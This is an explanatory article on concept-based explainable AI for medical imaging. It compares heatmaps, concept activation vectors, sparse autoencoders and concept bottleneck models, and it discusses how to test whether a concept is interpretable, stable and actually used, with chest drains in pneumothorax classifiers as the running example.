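# Requirements for a valid concept in explainable AI: interpretability, stability and model use

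## What is a concept in explainable AI, and how is one found in a model?

Explainable AI is machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. Most of these models are neural networks, which turn an input such as an X-ray into an output such as a diagnosis through millions of multiplications and additions. Hardly any of these operations correspond to something a radiologist would recognise. Concept-based explanation describes the computation in the vocabulary of the model's users, such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) or "chest drain" in medicine, and "stripes" or "beak" in photographs of animals.

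Explainable AI has no settled definition of "concept". *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2017 to mid-2023, quotes a definition that includes "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". It sorts the concepts researchers use into four kinds: attributes that people define, clusters of similar samples, representative training images or parts of them, and phrases from a textual description of a class. In each case, someone matches a human description to a pattern of numbers inside a model, and the match can be wrong. A candidate concept is a pattern that someone has proposed as a concept but that has not yet passed the relevant tests.

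### Why heatmaps led to concepts

The older kind of explanation is the heatmap, or saliency or attribution map, which colours each part of an image according to how strongly it influenced the output. Poeta and colleagues describe its limitation as showing where a network is looking but not what it is seeing. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of a bird that a classifier labels "Northern Flicker". The heatmap marks the head, above all the black eye and a red stripe, but it does not show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered, so the user has to guess.

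People are bad at guessing from a heatmap what a model relies on. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs with captions written into them, then tested each network without captions to work out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. They showed heatmaps to 50 online workers, who rated how much each mattered to the model. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The test was small, with three object classes and two heatmap methods, but the heatmaps seem to have failed it.

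In chest X-rays, heatmaps often miss even the location of a finding. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared a common heatmap method, Grad-CAM, with radiologists who marked the same findings. The heatmap's brightest point fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings in the better of two models, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. To test whether heatmaps help catch wrong outputs, they built an error detector from the model's own confidence, tuned it at the training hospital, and then added a measure of how tightly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. This raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retuned the detector with labels from each new hospital, the heatmap measure helped somewhat with missed findings (by up to 0.052)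 but not with false alarms. Chapagai and colleagues did not put concepts through the same test, so these results count against heatmaps but not yet in favour of concepts.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is often easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. Labelling the drains in the test set confirmed that the classifier did worse on cases without one. Of the pneumothorax cases, 80% had a drain.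 The classifier's AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without, a difference that was not visible in the overall AUC of 0.87.

A drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the pneumothorax. The classifier was therefore weakest on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the data but isn't evidence of the disease, is called a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists the chest drain as an example, along with pen marks in photographs of skin lesions.

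The gap in AUC does not prove that the classifier responds to the tube, because patients with drains might have had larger collapses, which are easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) weakens that explanation, because its pneumothorax classifiers were more confident when a drain was in the picture, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. The effect also varies between models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of MedCLIP, a model that learned from chest X-rays and medical text, and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Researchers still use the pairing of drains and pneumothorax as a test bed. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), for example, deliberately uses training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases contain a drain.

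Suppose someone examining a pneumothorax classifier finds a pattern in it that takes high values on X-rays with a chest drain. A heatmap would do little to show whether the pattern represents the drain or the air it removes, because both lie in the same part of the chest.

### Activations and directions

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear rule (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the new list on. The activation is the list that one layer produces for one image. Layers in image networks often produce a grid of values instead, which Kim and colleagues flatten into a single list. These lists are long. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) uses two image models whose activations have 1,536 and 1,024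 entries.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) explains that researchers turned to patterns spread across many units because single units tend to respond to several unrelated things. The simplest such pattern is a direction, a fixed set of weights, one for each entry of the activation.

Take a layer with only two units. An X-ray produces the activation h = (2, 1), and the candidate concept "chest drain" is the direction v = (0.8, 0.6). The image's score on the candidate is the dot product of the two:

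h·v = 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2

Because v has length 1, the score is how far h extends in the direction of v. A very different activation, (2.75, 0), also scores 2.2. The score captures only one aspect of the activation, which makes it easy to read and also makes the method used to find v matter a lot.

### Directions from labelled examples

The most direct way to get v is to supply examples. An analyst collects X-rays that show a drain and others that do not, runs both sets through the trained classifier without altering it, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a second, very small classifier on those activations:

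p(drain) = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only the weights w and the offset b. This classifier is a linear probe. Its weight vector w points at right angles to the boundary between the two sets, from "no drain" towards "drain", and Kim and colleagues named it the concept activation vector, or CAV. Dividing w by its length gives a v like the one above. In one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough.

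The same probe also shows whether the drain is decodable at that layer, meaning that the probe can predict drains accurately on images it was not trained on. Kim and colleagues found that colours were decodable throughout a network, while objects and people became decodable mainly in the later layers. But Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that the probe and the model are trained separately, so the probe may pick up a correlation that the model never uses. A random set of images also yields a CAV, so obtaining one does not show that the images share a meaningful concept.

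In practice, the main limit is the supply of reliable labels. For ChestX-ray14, people have marked drains by hand in 3,709 images with pneumothorax, but the drain labels for images without pneumothorax come from another classifier. Pedersen and colleagues checked five of these images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Such errors put images with drains on the wrong side of the boundary, which changes the direction of the resulting v.

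### Features without labels

The alternative is to let an algorithm propose the patterns and ask afterwards what they mean. An early version of this relied on clustering: cut the images of a class into segments, group the segments whose activations are similar, and inspect each group by eye. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the more flexible tool. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The encoder computes a strength for every entry and keeps only the K largest:

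z = TopK(ReLU(W h + b))

The decoder adds up the dictionary directions d₁, d₂, … in those strengths:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

Training minimises the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, averaged over all images:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖², with at most K of the strengths above zero

An SAE feature is one dictionary entry, with a fixed direction and a strength that varies by image. In the two-unit example, let the dictionary contain d₁ = (0.8, 0.6), which is the earlier direction v, and d₂ = (0.6, −0.8). Then h = (2, 1) is exactly 2.2 d₁ + 0.4 d₂. If the SAE may use only one entry, it keeps 2.2 d₁ = (1.76, 1.32), with a loss of 0.16. The SAE is trained without labels for drains, so it would learn d₁ only if that direction helped to rebuild many activations with few entries. Rocchi and colleagues show that clustering fits the same scheme with a stricter rule, that each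 activation gets a single dictionary entry at strength 1.

Wesp and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 8,192 features on activations from 909,873 CT and MRI images. For one of the two models, ten features were enough to recover 87.8% of the performance that the full activation gives on tasks such as recognising anatomy. As a control, they repeated the procedure on an untrained model with random weights. Some of those SAEs rebuilt the activations almost as well (the best explained 91.5% of the variance, against 94.1% for the trained model), but their features were far worse for recognising anatomy. A low loss therefore shows that the features fit the activations, but not that they are meaningful.

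### Concepts as a layer of the model

Probes and SAEs both examine a model that already exists. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the concepts in its design. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)). The network g takes an image x and outputs one score for each concept on a fixed list; f takes those scores, and nothing else, and outputs the diagnosis. Training needs images with labels c for the concepts as well as y for the diagnosis, and in the joint version it minimises

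loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where L_Y measures the error in the diagnosis, L_C the error in each concept, and λ how much the concepts count. Other versions train g first and then f on its outputs, or train f separately on the true concept labels. A user can overwrite a concept score and watch the diagnosis respond, which is the design's main attraction.

On 36,369 knee X-rays labelled with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, the joint model predicted arthritis severity slightly better than an ordinary network (an error of 0.418 against 0.441). It also predicted the concepts better than linear probes on the ordinary network (0.543 against 0.680). Some concepts that people care about are evidently hard to read out of a model that was not trained to represent them.

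The drawback of a concept bottleneck model is that someone must choose the list of concepts in advance. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) uses eleven concepts chosen with a radiologist and extracts their labels from written reports by searching for set phrases. Pneumothorax has a strong link to "absent lung markings" and a weak one to "pleural disease". The list omits chest drains, which is medically sensible, but information about drains may still enter the other concepts' scores, a problem called leakage.

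### Putting names on directions

A CAV is named after the examples used to define it, and a bottleneck score after its label. An SAE feature is identified only by its number in a dictionary. Naming thousands of these features by hand is tedious, so researchers now use vision-language models for much of this work. These models, the best known of which is CLIP, have one encoder for images and one for text, trained to place an image near its description in a shared vector space.

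*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) applies the idea to models that read mammograms. It computes the similarity between every image in a set and every term in a list of candidates, which gives each term a profile across the images. Each unit of the model under study also has a profile, made up of its activations on the same images, and is labeled with the term whose profile matches best. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) uses a linear map to bring another model's activations into CLIP's space, where a phrase can serve directly as a direction. Sorting lobster photographs by the direction for "red food" put the uncooked lobsters last. *LG-CAV* (2024) uses the shared space to train CAVs with guidance from language.

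A generative model can also write the name from scratch. For each feature, Wesp and colleagues took the twenty images that activated it most, picked the five least alike, and had MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, describe what those five had in common. *MedSAE* (2025) used MedGemma to name features of MedCLIP, and two of its best-scoring features were named "Normal adult chest radiograph" and a normal chest X-ray with clear lungs, heart and rib cage. Either MedCLIP has two features for nearly the same thing, or the names don't capture how the two differ. The paper warns that the result is sensitive to the choice of top images.

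The chest drain shows how this can go wrong. If most of the images that activate a feature show both a drain and a pneumothorax, and the list of terms includes "pneumothorax" but no word for the drain, the feature will probably be labelled "pneumothorax" even if it detects the drain, which is only a shortcut.

### Three requirements

A name is therefore a hypothesis about a candidate concept. The field has no agreed standard for accepting a candidate, but its tests address three requirements. Interpretability means people, in medicine usually clinicians, can say what the candidate stands for and recognise new instances of it. Semantic stability means the candidate keeps the same meaning when researchers repeat the analysis or the images change. Functional use means changing the candidate changes the model's output.

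## Which requirements must a concept meet, and why is none of them enough?

Explainability research has produced many more methods than definitions. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer set questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanation was the most common topic, at 31% of the papers. Of all 617, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers agreed with a manual check in 88% of 25 sampled cases. Several groups have still published lists of requirements for concepts or explanations, and all of these lists overlap with the three requirements of interpretability, semantic stability and functional use.

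### The published lists

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, found concepts by clustering image segments. They considered it "not easy" to define a concept precisely, so they listed three properties instead. Meaningfulness means that an example of the concept makes sense on its own (a patch of stripes does, but a single pixel does not) and that different people associate similar meanings with it. Coherency means that examples of the concept look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. Importance means that the concept must be present for a class to be predicted correctly. They offered the list as a starting point.

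Their idea of importance is ambiguous. It could mean importance to the network, which is what functional use means, or importance to the definition of the class. They illustrate it with the object in the picture, which is necessary for the prediction, and the background colour, which is not. But in the network they examined, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of 50 training images they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. A picture can show basketball without a jersey, so the jersey mattered to the network but not to the definition of the class.

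Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, wrote one list for explanations and another for concepts. Their model computes its output as

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θ_k(x)h_k(x))

where hᵢ(x) is the strength of concept i in image x, θᵢ(x) is its relevance to the output for that image, and g combines the products, for instance by adding them. An explanation should be explicit (people understand it immediately), faithful (the relevance scores reflect true importance) and stable (similar images get similar explanations). They define stability by a limit on how fast the relevance scores may change near an image x₀:

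‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

for some constant L. This keeps θ steady but leaves the meaning of each hᵢ open. A concept that stands for chest drains at one hospital and for heart-monitor wires at another could satisfy it. The list for the concepts themselves consists of fidelity (together they preserve the relevant information in the image), diversity (a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent an image) and grounding (people can interpret each one immediately). It does not include stability.

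De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, list three requirements for models that learn concepts without concept labels. Representativity means that the concepts capture the key features of the image, completeness that they support accurate predictions, and alignment that they correspond to things people understand. Training includes a term for each requirement, so the concepts must rebuild the image, predict the class, and stay close to a preset pattern in which each concept is either on or off and is on in a fixed share of images. The third term, for alignment, uses no human concepts. De Santis and colleagues expect people to find on-or-off concepts easier to understand, and they ran a user study to check.

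In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose four criteria for explanations in medical imaging devices. The paper does not represent the agency's policy. An explanation is consistent if it barely changes when the image changes slightly, for example through noise or a small rotation. It is plausible if it matches what an expert would point to, and it has fidelity if it matches how the model reached its output. It is useful if it helps a clinician do a task, which requires it to be clinically relevant and understandable. The researchers set no passing thresholds. They designed the criteria for heatmaps but regard them as a starting point for other explanations, including concepts.

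| List | Interpretability | Semantic stability | Functional use | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | meaningfulness | coherency, in part | importance | – |
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, for explanations | explicitness | stability, but of the relevance scores | faithfulness | – |
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, for concepts | grounding | – | – | fidelity, diversity |
| De Santis and colleagues | alignment | – | completeness, in part | representativity |
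| Lago and colleagues | usefulness, in part | consistency, under small changes to the image | fidelity | plausibility, clinical relevance |

Semantic stability has the weakest support in these lists. Coherency concerns a single collection of examples, so a concept can be coherent and still fail to reappear in a second analysis. Completeness only partly matches functional use because it is a property of a whole set of concepts, and a set can be complete while some of its members contribute nothing. Papers also use the same term differently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "fidelity" to mean preserving information about the image, while Lago and colleagues use it to mean agreement with the model's workings.

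Plausibility is not a requirement here because rejecting implausible concepts would discard evidence of shortcuts. Lago and colleagues give the example of an explanation that highlights patient information in the background of an image. That information is not a plausible sign of disease, but the explanation may correctly describe a flawed classifier. The same is true of a chest drain in a pneumothorax classifier. Lago and colleagues recommend testing consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness in that order, which saves clinicians' time because only usefulness needs a study with medical professionals. But an explanation that exposes a shortcut would fail on plausibility before anyone tested its fidelity.

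No published list seems to apply exactly these three requirements to concepts in medical imaging. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, a review, comes close by recommending that researchers measure the faithfulness of explanations (how they respond to counterfactual changes), their stability (whether they repeat across runs) and their utility (whether clinicians make better decisions faster). These standards are for explanations in general. Utility also goes beyond interpretability, since a radiologist may recognise a chest drain at once without making a better decision.

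### Formal definitions

A list of desirable properties leaves open what sort of thing a concept is. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define it as a set of objects M paired with a set of sentences T, such that

T = γ(M) and M = β(T)

Here β(T) is the set of all objects for which every sentence in T is true, and γ(M) is the set of all sentences true of every object in M. Going from the sentences to the objects and back must return the same sentences.

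In a collection of four X-rays, A and B show a drain and a pneumothorax, C shows only a pneumothorax, and D shows neither. The sentence "has a drain" is true only of A and B, but "has a pneumothorax" is also true of both, so "drain" on its own is not a concept in this collection. It becomes one if we add X-ray E, from a patient whose lung has re-expanded but whose drain is still in place, because "has a drain" is then the only sentence true of all three X-rays that show a drain. On this definition, which concepts exist depends on which images are available.

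To connect this with neural networks, Barbiero and colleagues replace membership in M with a probability, which is what a concept bottleneck model outputs for each concept. They also define interpretability relative to a user. A model is interpretable to a radiologist if translating the input into the radiologist's terms and letting the radiologist draw the conclusion always gives the same answer as letting the model draw the conclusion and translating that. Checking this for every possible input is infeasible, since even a picture of ten by ten black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰, so they first compress the input into a small number of concepts.

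Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, drop the sentences and define a concept as a set of data points. A unit, which is one or more SAE features, also has a set, made up of the inputs on which all of its features are active. They distinguish three degrees of match between a concept and a unit:

- The unit detects the concept if it is active on all of the concept's examples. This is a weak condition, because a feature that is active on every image detects every concept.
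- The unit separates the concept if, in addition, it is inactive on all other data points in the collection.
- The unit approximates the concept if the two sets also match outside the collection, up to a permitted error.

They measure imperfect separation by the share of data points that belong to only one of the two sets. If 20 of 100 X-rays show a drain, and a feature is active on 18 of them and on 7 others, the error is (2 + 7)/100 = 0.09.

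A concept can be clear to a radiologist and still have no single feature that separates it, however large the SAE. In an SAE that uses only the ReLU rule, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose that each activation is a single number, that an image with a drain has the value 2, and that two images without a drain have the values 1 and 3. No single feature separates the drain image, but two features can if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5, because only the drain image activates both. If the drain images instead have the values 1 and 3 and the other image has the value 2, any feature that is active for both drain images is also active for the other image, so requiring several features to be active together does not work either.

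Defining concepts by their examples has the drawback that two ideas become one whenever they apply to the same images. If every drain in a collection comes with a pneumothorax, "drain" and "drain with pneumothorax" are the same set. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, avoid this by asking what happens when someone changes one property and leaves the others alone. They picture a person with a set of knobs, each controlling one property of the image, who watches the model's concept scores while turning them. A score m is aligned with a property g if

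m = μ(g, noise)

where μ meets two conditions. As long as g stays fixed, m must not respond to forced changes in any other property. And as g increases, m must on average always rise or always fall.

A score of 2 × drain + 1 × pneumothorax breaks the first condition, because it changes with pneumothorax even when the drain stays the same. The score (p − 50)², where p is the percentage of the lung that has collapsed, meets the first condition but breaks the second. It is 900 for both a 20% and an 80% collapse, so it can't distinguish a mild case from a severe one. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) proposes the stricter rule that the model's score must move in the same direction as the user's own concept.

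In patients, drains and pneumothorax do not occur independently, so changing one without the other would mean editing the image. Marconato and colleagues also treat the harder case in which human concepts influence one another. Their definition also depends on the person, since a term such as "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to a patient.

These definitions all relate images or human ideas to a score, but none requires the model's output to depend on that score. Marconato and colleagues explicitly set that question aside. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that Poeta and colleagues do include importance for the model's decisions in their definition of a concept.

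### Meeting two requirements and failing the third

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of an explanation. Causal validity means that changing the highlighted feature changes the prediction, and causability means that the explanation makes medical sense to an expert. The paper notes that a model can satisfy either without the other. Similarly, a concept can meet some of the requirements of interpretability, semantic stability and functional use without meeting all three, as three invented chest X-ray cases show.

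A candidate can be interpretable and stable but unused. Let the direction v = (0.8, 0.6) represent chest drains in a layer with two units. Radiologists recognise drains in its top images, and the direction comes back in every analysis and at every hospital. The rest of the network computes its pneumothorax score as

y = 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂

For the activation h = (2, 1), the drain score is 2.2 and y is 0.4. Adding v gives (2.8, 1.6), which raises the drain score to 3.2 but leaves y at 0.4. The two sets of weights are at right angles, so no change along v can affect the output. A hospital would therefore be wrong to blame this direction for missed pneumothoraces. Real cases are less clear-cut. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, an endoscopy study, one method indicated that a model associated a visible instrument with normal images,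 but the instrument was insignificant for that class under another method.

Now suppose the classifier does use its drain direction, and radiologists at the hospital that supplied the images always recognise drains in it. At a second hospital, where most patients wear wires for heart monitoring, the direction responds mainly to the wires. Radiologists there can also see what it stands for, and changing it still changes the output. The direction is interpretable and functionally used at both hospitals, but it is not stable, so anyone who still labels it "chest drain" at the second hospital will misread the model. Retraining can cause a similar problem. In *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations*, a study of heart recordings, some concepts passed a significance test and a check for confounding in one trained model, then reversed direction when the same design was retrained from another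 random start.

In the remaining case, a candidate is stable and the model uses it, but people cannot interpret it. For example, the software of portable X-ray machines might leave a faint texture on the image. Hospitals use these machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the texture would be correlated with severe disease. A direction that tracks the texture could appear in every analysis, respond in the same way at every hospital and raise the predicted risk of pneumothorax. Yet radiologists might see nothing in common among the images that activate it most. Without a name for the direction, nobody can judge whether it is a shortcut or a sign of disease.

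Whether a candidate fails on interpretability also depends on who examines it. In *Glyph* (2026), an automated method that relied on radiology reports could interpret 52.5% of the concepts found in a medical imaging model. It could not interpret feature I76, but radiologists who looked at the images themselves recognized a shared pattern of severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel.

The requirements are separate but related. People can recognise new instances of a candidate concept only if it means the same thing across at least some images, so a candidate with no stability cannot be interpretable.

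### What should count as a concept of the model?

Researchers disagree about whether a concept has to be interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that is identifiable across different contexts, and treats human interpretability as a property that only some concepts have. Zhang and colleagues likewise count any set of inputs that activates a unit as a concept. A unit that is active on both tigers and cars seems to mix two concepts only because human language has no word for the combination. Such a broad definition is reasonable for research into how networks work, but a concept without a name cannot be used to explain a diagnosis to a clinician.

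People can, however, extend their vocabulary. In *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022) compare naming a network's patterns to what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which is replacing a vague concept with a similar one that is more exact, more fruitful and simpler. On this view, a pattern's lack of a name may be a reason to coin one.

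A harder dispute is whether a property that a model encodes but does not use counts as one of its concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, here a pattern of activations, from its content, here a chest drain. It describes a representation as a part of a system whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. This is a reason not to call an unused pattern a concept of the model. But philosophers disagree about whether an internal state needs such a function to count as a representation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts that view with another, which requires only that outsiders can assess the state as right or wrong. The definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* also does not mention use.

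Specifying the output resolves part of the disagreement. A model that reports both pneumothorax and medical devices may use its drain direction for the devices and ignore it for the pneumothorax. The direction then has a function in the model but does not explain the pneumothorax result. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should match each claim to its evidence. Decoding a concept from a model shows only a correlation, so a claim that the model uses the concept requires an intervention. Researchers can therefore report that a model encodes drains without settling the philosophical question, provided that nobody presents this encoding as the reason for a diagnosis.

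Instability may come from the extraction method rather than the concept. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that many extraction methods do not reliably recover one standard set of features. For example, the activation (2, 1) equals both 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.4 × (0.6, −0.8) and 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). Two runs of an SAE could therefore learn different pairs of directions that both reconstruct the activation exactly. In a layer with many units, such pairs could span the same plane in every run while the directions within it changed.

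*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this. The SAE features that changed from run to run often reflected a small, reproducible group of directions. This suggests that the model has some stable structure, but it does not validate the name given to a single feature, because only the group was reproducible. Each unstable feature also had little effect on the model's predictions, so its instability was a warning about the feature as well as a defect of the method. If researchers retrain the network itself, as in the heart-recording study, the concepts may also change because the second network learned something different, even if the method works well.

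Joshi and colleagues also argue that what an interpreter can discover about a model depends on the interactions available. They compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Their claim concerns which interpretations the evidence can rule out, not which things exist. A representation seems to have a meaning before anyone tests it, just as the filing was magnetised before anyone used the magnet. If a developer has only X-rays in which drains and pneumothoraces occur together, more X-rays of the same kind will never show which of the two a direction represents. The developer could find out by using X-rays of untreated patients or images edited to remove the drain.

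## How is it tested whether people can understand a concept?

Anyone who labels a feature "chest drain" claims that the images which activate the feature show drains, and that images with drains activate the feature. *Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) describes how to test such claims. An analyst looks at an explanation, guesses what it means, and then checks whether the guess holds for every input that produces a similar explanation and whether every input for which the guess holds produces a similar explanation. If both are true, the explanation matches the human idea.

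In one of their examples of a mismatch, Cinà and colleagues show two heatmaps of the same dog photograph. The heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost identical, although the husky one seems sensible on its own because it highlights the snout and a paw. Similarly, a wrong name for a concept will sound right if it fits the few images someone has looked at. Cinà and colleagues wrote about heatmaps and did not try their procedure on data. Applying it by hand to thousands of features would take far too long, so researchers mostly rely on existing labels, other AI models or radiology reports, and only sometimes ask people.

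### Comparing features with human labels

If people have already marked which images show a drain, the test is a matter of counting. Take the earlier collection of 100 X-rays, 20 of which show a drain, and the feature that is active on 18 of these and on 7 others. Of the 25 images that activate the feature, 18 show a drain, so its precision is 0.72. Of the 20 images with a drain, 18 activate it, so its recall is 0.90. Precision answers the question whether active images show drains, and recall answers the reverse. The F1 score combines them:

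F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.80

An F1 score means little without a baseline. A feature that is active on all 100 images has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.33 even though the feature carries no information about drains.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 to match SAE features to labels for birds (such as a striped belly) and for objects in everyday photographs. Because an SAE often splits one concept across several features, Klotz and colleagues also match small groups of features to a concept. Suppose 20 images show a drain. One feature is active on 10 of them and on nothing else, while another is active on 8 of the remaining drain images and on 2 images without a drain. Their F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.53. The algorithm picks the better feature,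 sets aside the drain images it covers, and finds the feature that best fits the rest. It adds that feature only if the F1 of the whole group rises. Together, the two features are active on 18 drain images and 2 others, for an F1 of 0.90. In the experiments, groups of up to three features consistently matched the labels better than single features did. Because a larger dictionary offers more chances for an accidental match, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score that an SAE with random weights reaches by the same procedure.

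Even a good match can come from a correlation in the images, such as the one between drains and pneumothorax. Klotz and colleagues therefore built pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. An image generator edits a photograph so that, for example, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted while its pose and the background stay the same. A classifier and then people check the edits. For each pair, the features matched to "spotted" score +1 if they switch on as a group, −1 if they switch off and 0 if nothing changes. Δ_add is the average of these scores over all pairs, and Δ_rem is the same average for the attribute that disappears, here "plain". The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is then

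TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" features switch on 40 times and off 5 times, so that Δ_add is 0.35. If the "plain" features switch off 30 times and on 5 times, Δ_rem is −0.25 and the TAPAScore is 0.60, out of a possible 2. The score measures whether features respond to the concept, not whether the model's output responds to those features.

The most useful result is a sanity check on the metrics themselves. Klotz and colleagues computed each one for trained SAEs, for an untrained SAE and for random activations. Their matching score and the TAPAScore both fell clearly without training, the TAPAScore almost to zero. Three metrics from earlier work did worse:

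- The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images are that activate a feature, barely changed.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which trains a predictor to relate features to attributes, was insensitive on the bird images but not on the everyday photographs.
- CKNNA, which measures whether images that are neighbours in the original model remain neighbours in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

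The two monosemanticity scores are meant for single features, but the experiment averaged them over whole SAEs. Even so, a good average on these metrics is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything people would recognise.

In experiments with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features, larger ones did not reliably help. On the bird images, one common type of SAE (TopK) matched the labels increasingly well up to 2,048 features, but its TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. More of its matches must have been correlations that broke down when only the attribute changed. Other types declined less, and one did best on everyday photographs with 2,048 features, so no single size was best for all cases. All the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the labels, so the activations contained information about the attributes that the SAEs did not isolate in individual features.

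Wesp and colleagues had labels for 121 organs in their CT and MRI images, a level of detail that is rare in medical data. For each feature, they took the ten images that activated it most and listed the organs visible in each. The feature's score, from 0 to 1, was the product of two measures, one of how much the lists overlapped and one of how few organs dominated them. They averaged this score over the ten best features of each SAE. SAEs on DINOv3, a model trained on general images, scored between 0.356 and 0.714. SAEs on BiomedParse, a biomedical model, scored between 0.036 and 0.394. SAEs on a version of BiomedParse with random weights scored between 0.038 and 0.202, so the worst SAEs on the trained model did no better than those on an untrained one.

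This test also uses only the images that activate the feature most strongly, so it can show that those images have organs in common but not that other images of the same organs activate the feature. Any test based on labels will also miss concepts that nobody labelled. For example, organ labels can't reveal a feature for chest drains.

### Letting one model name a feature and another judge the name

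Automated naming needs a vocabulary but no labelled images. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* uses 763 terms, of which 369 concern mammography and 394 are everyday words for materials, objects, colours and nature. Two radiologists helped compile the vocabulary. The matching procedure always returns the closest term, even when none of the terms is right, so the names need to be checked.

The paper checks whether people can understand a concept by looking at examples. On a set of 84 mammograms, half of them with breast implants, four of the five best-matching terms for neuron 451 mention implants, and four of the five images that activate it most show them. The image result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a neuron that ignored implants would still have at least four implant images in its top five about 18% of the time, and the layer has hundreds of neurons from which to pick an example. Neuron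 242 is a more convincing example, since all five of its best-matching terms contain the word "calcification" and all five of its top images show several of these small calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer.

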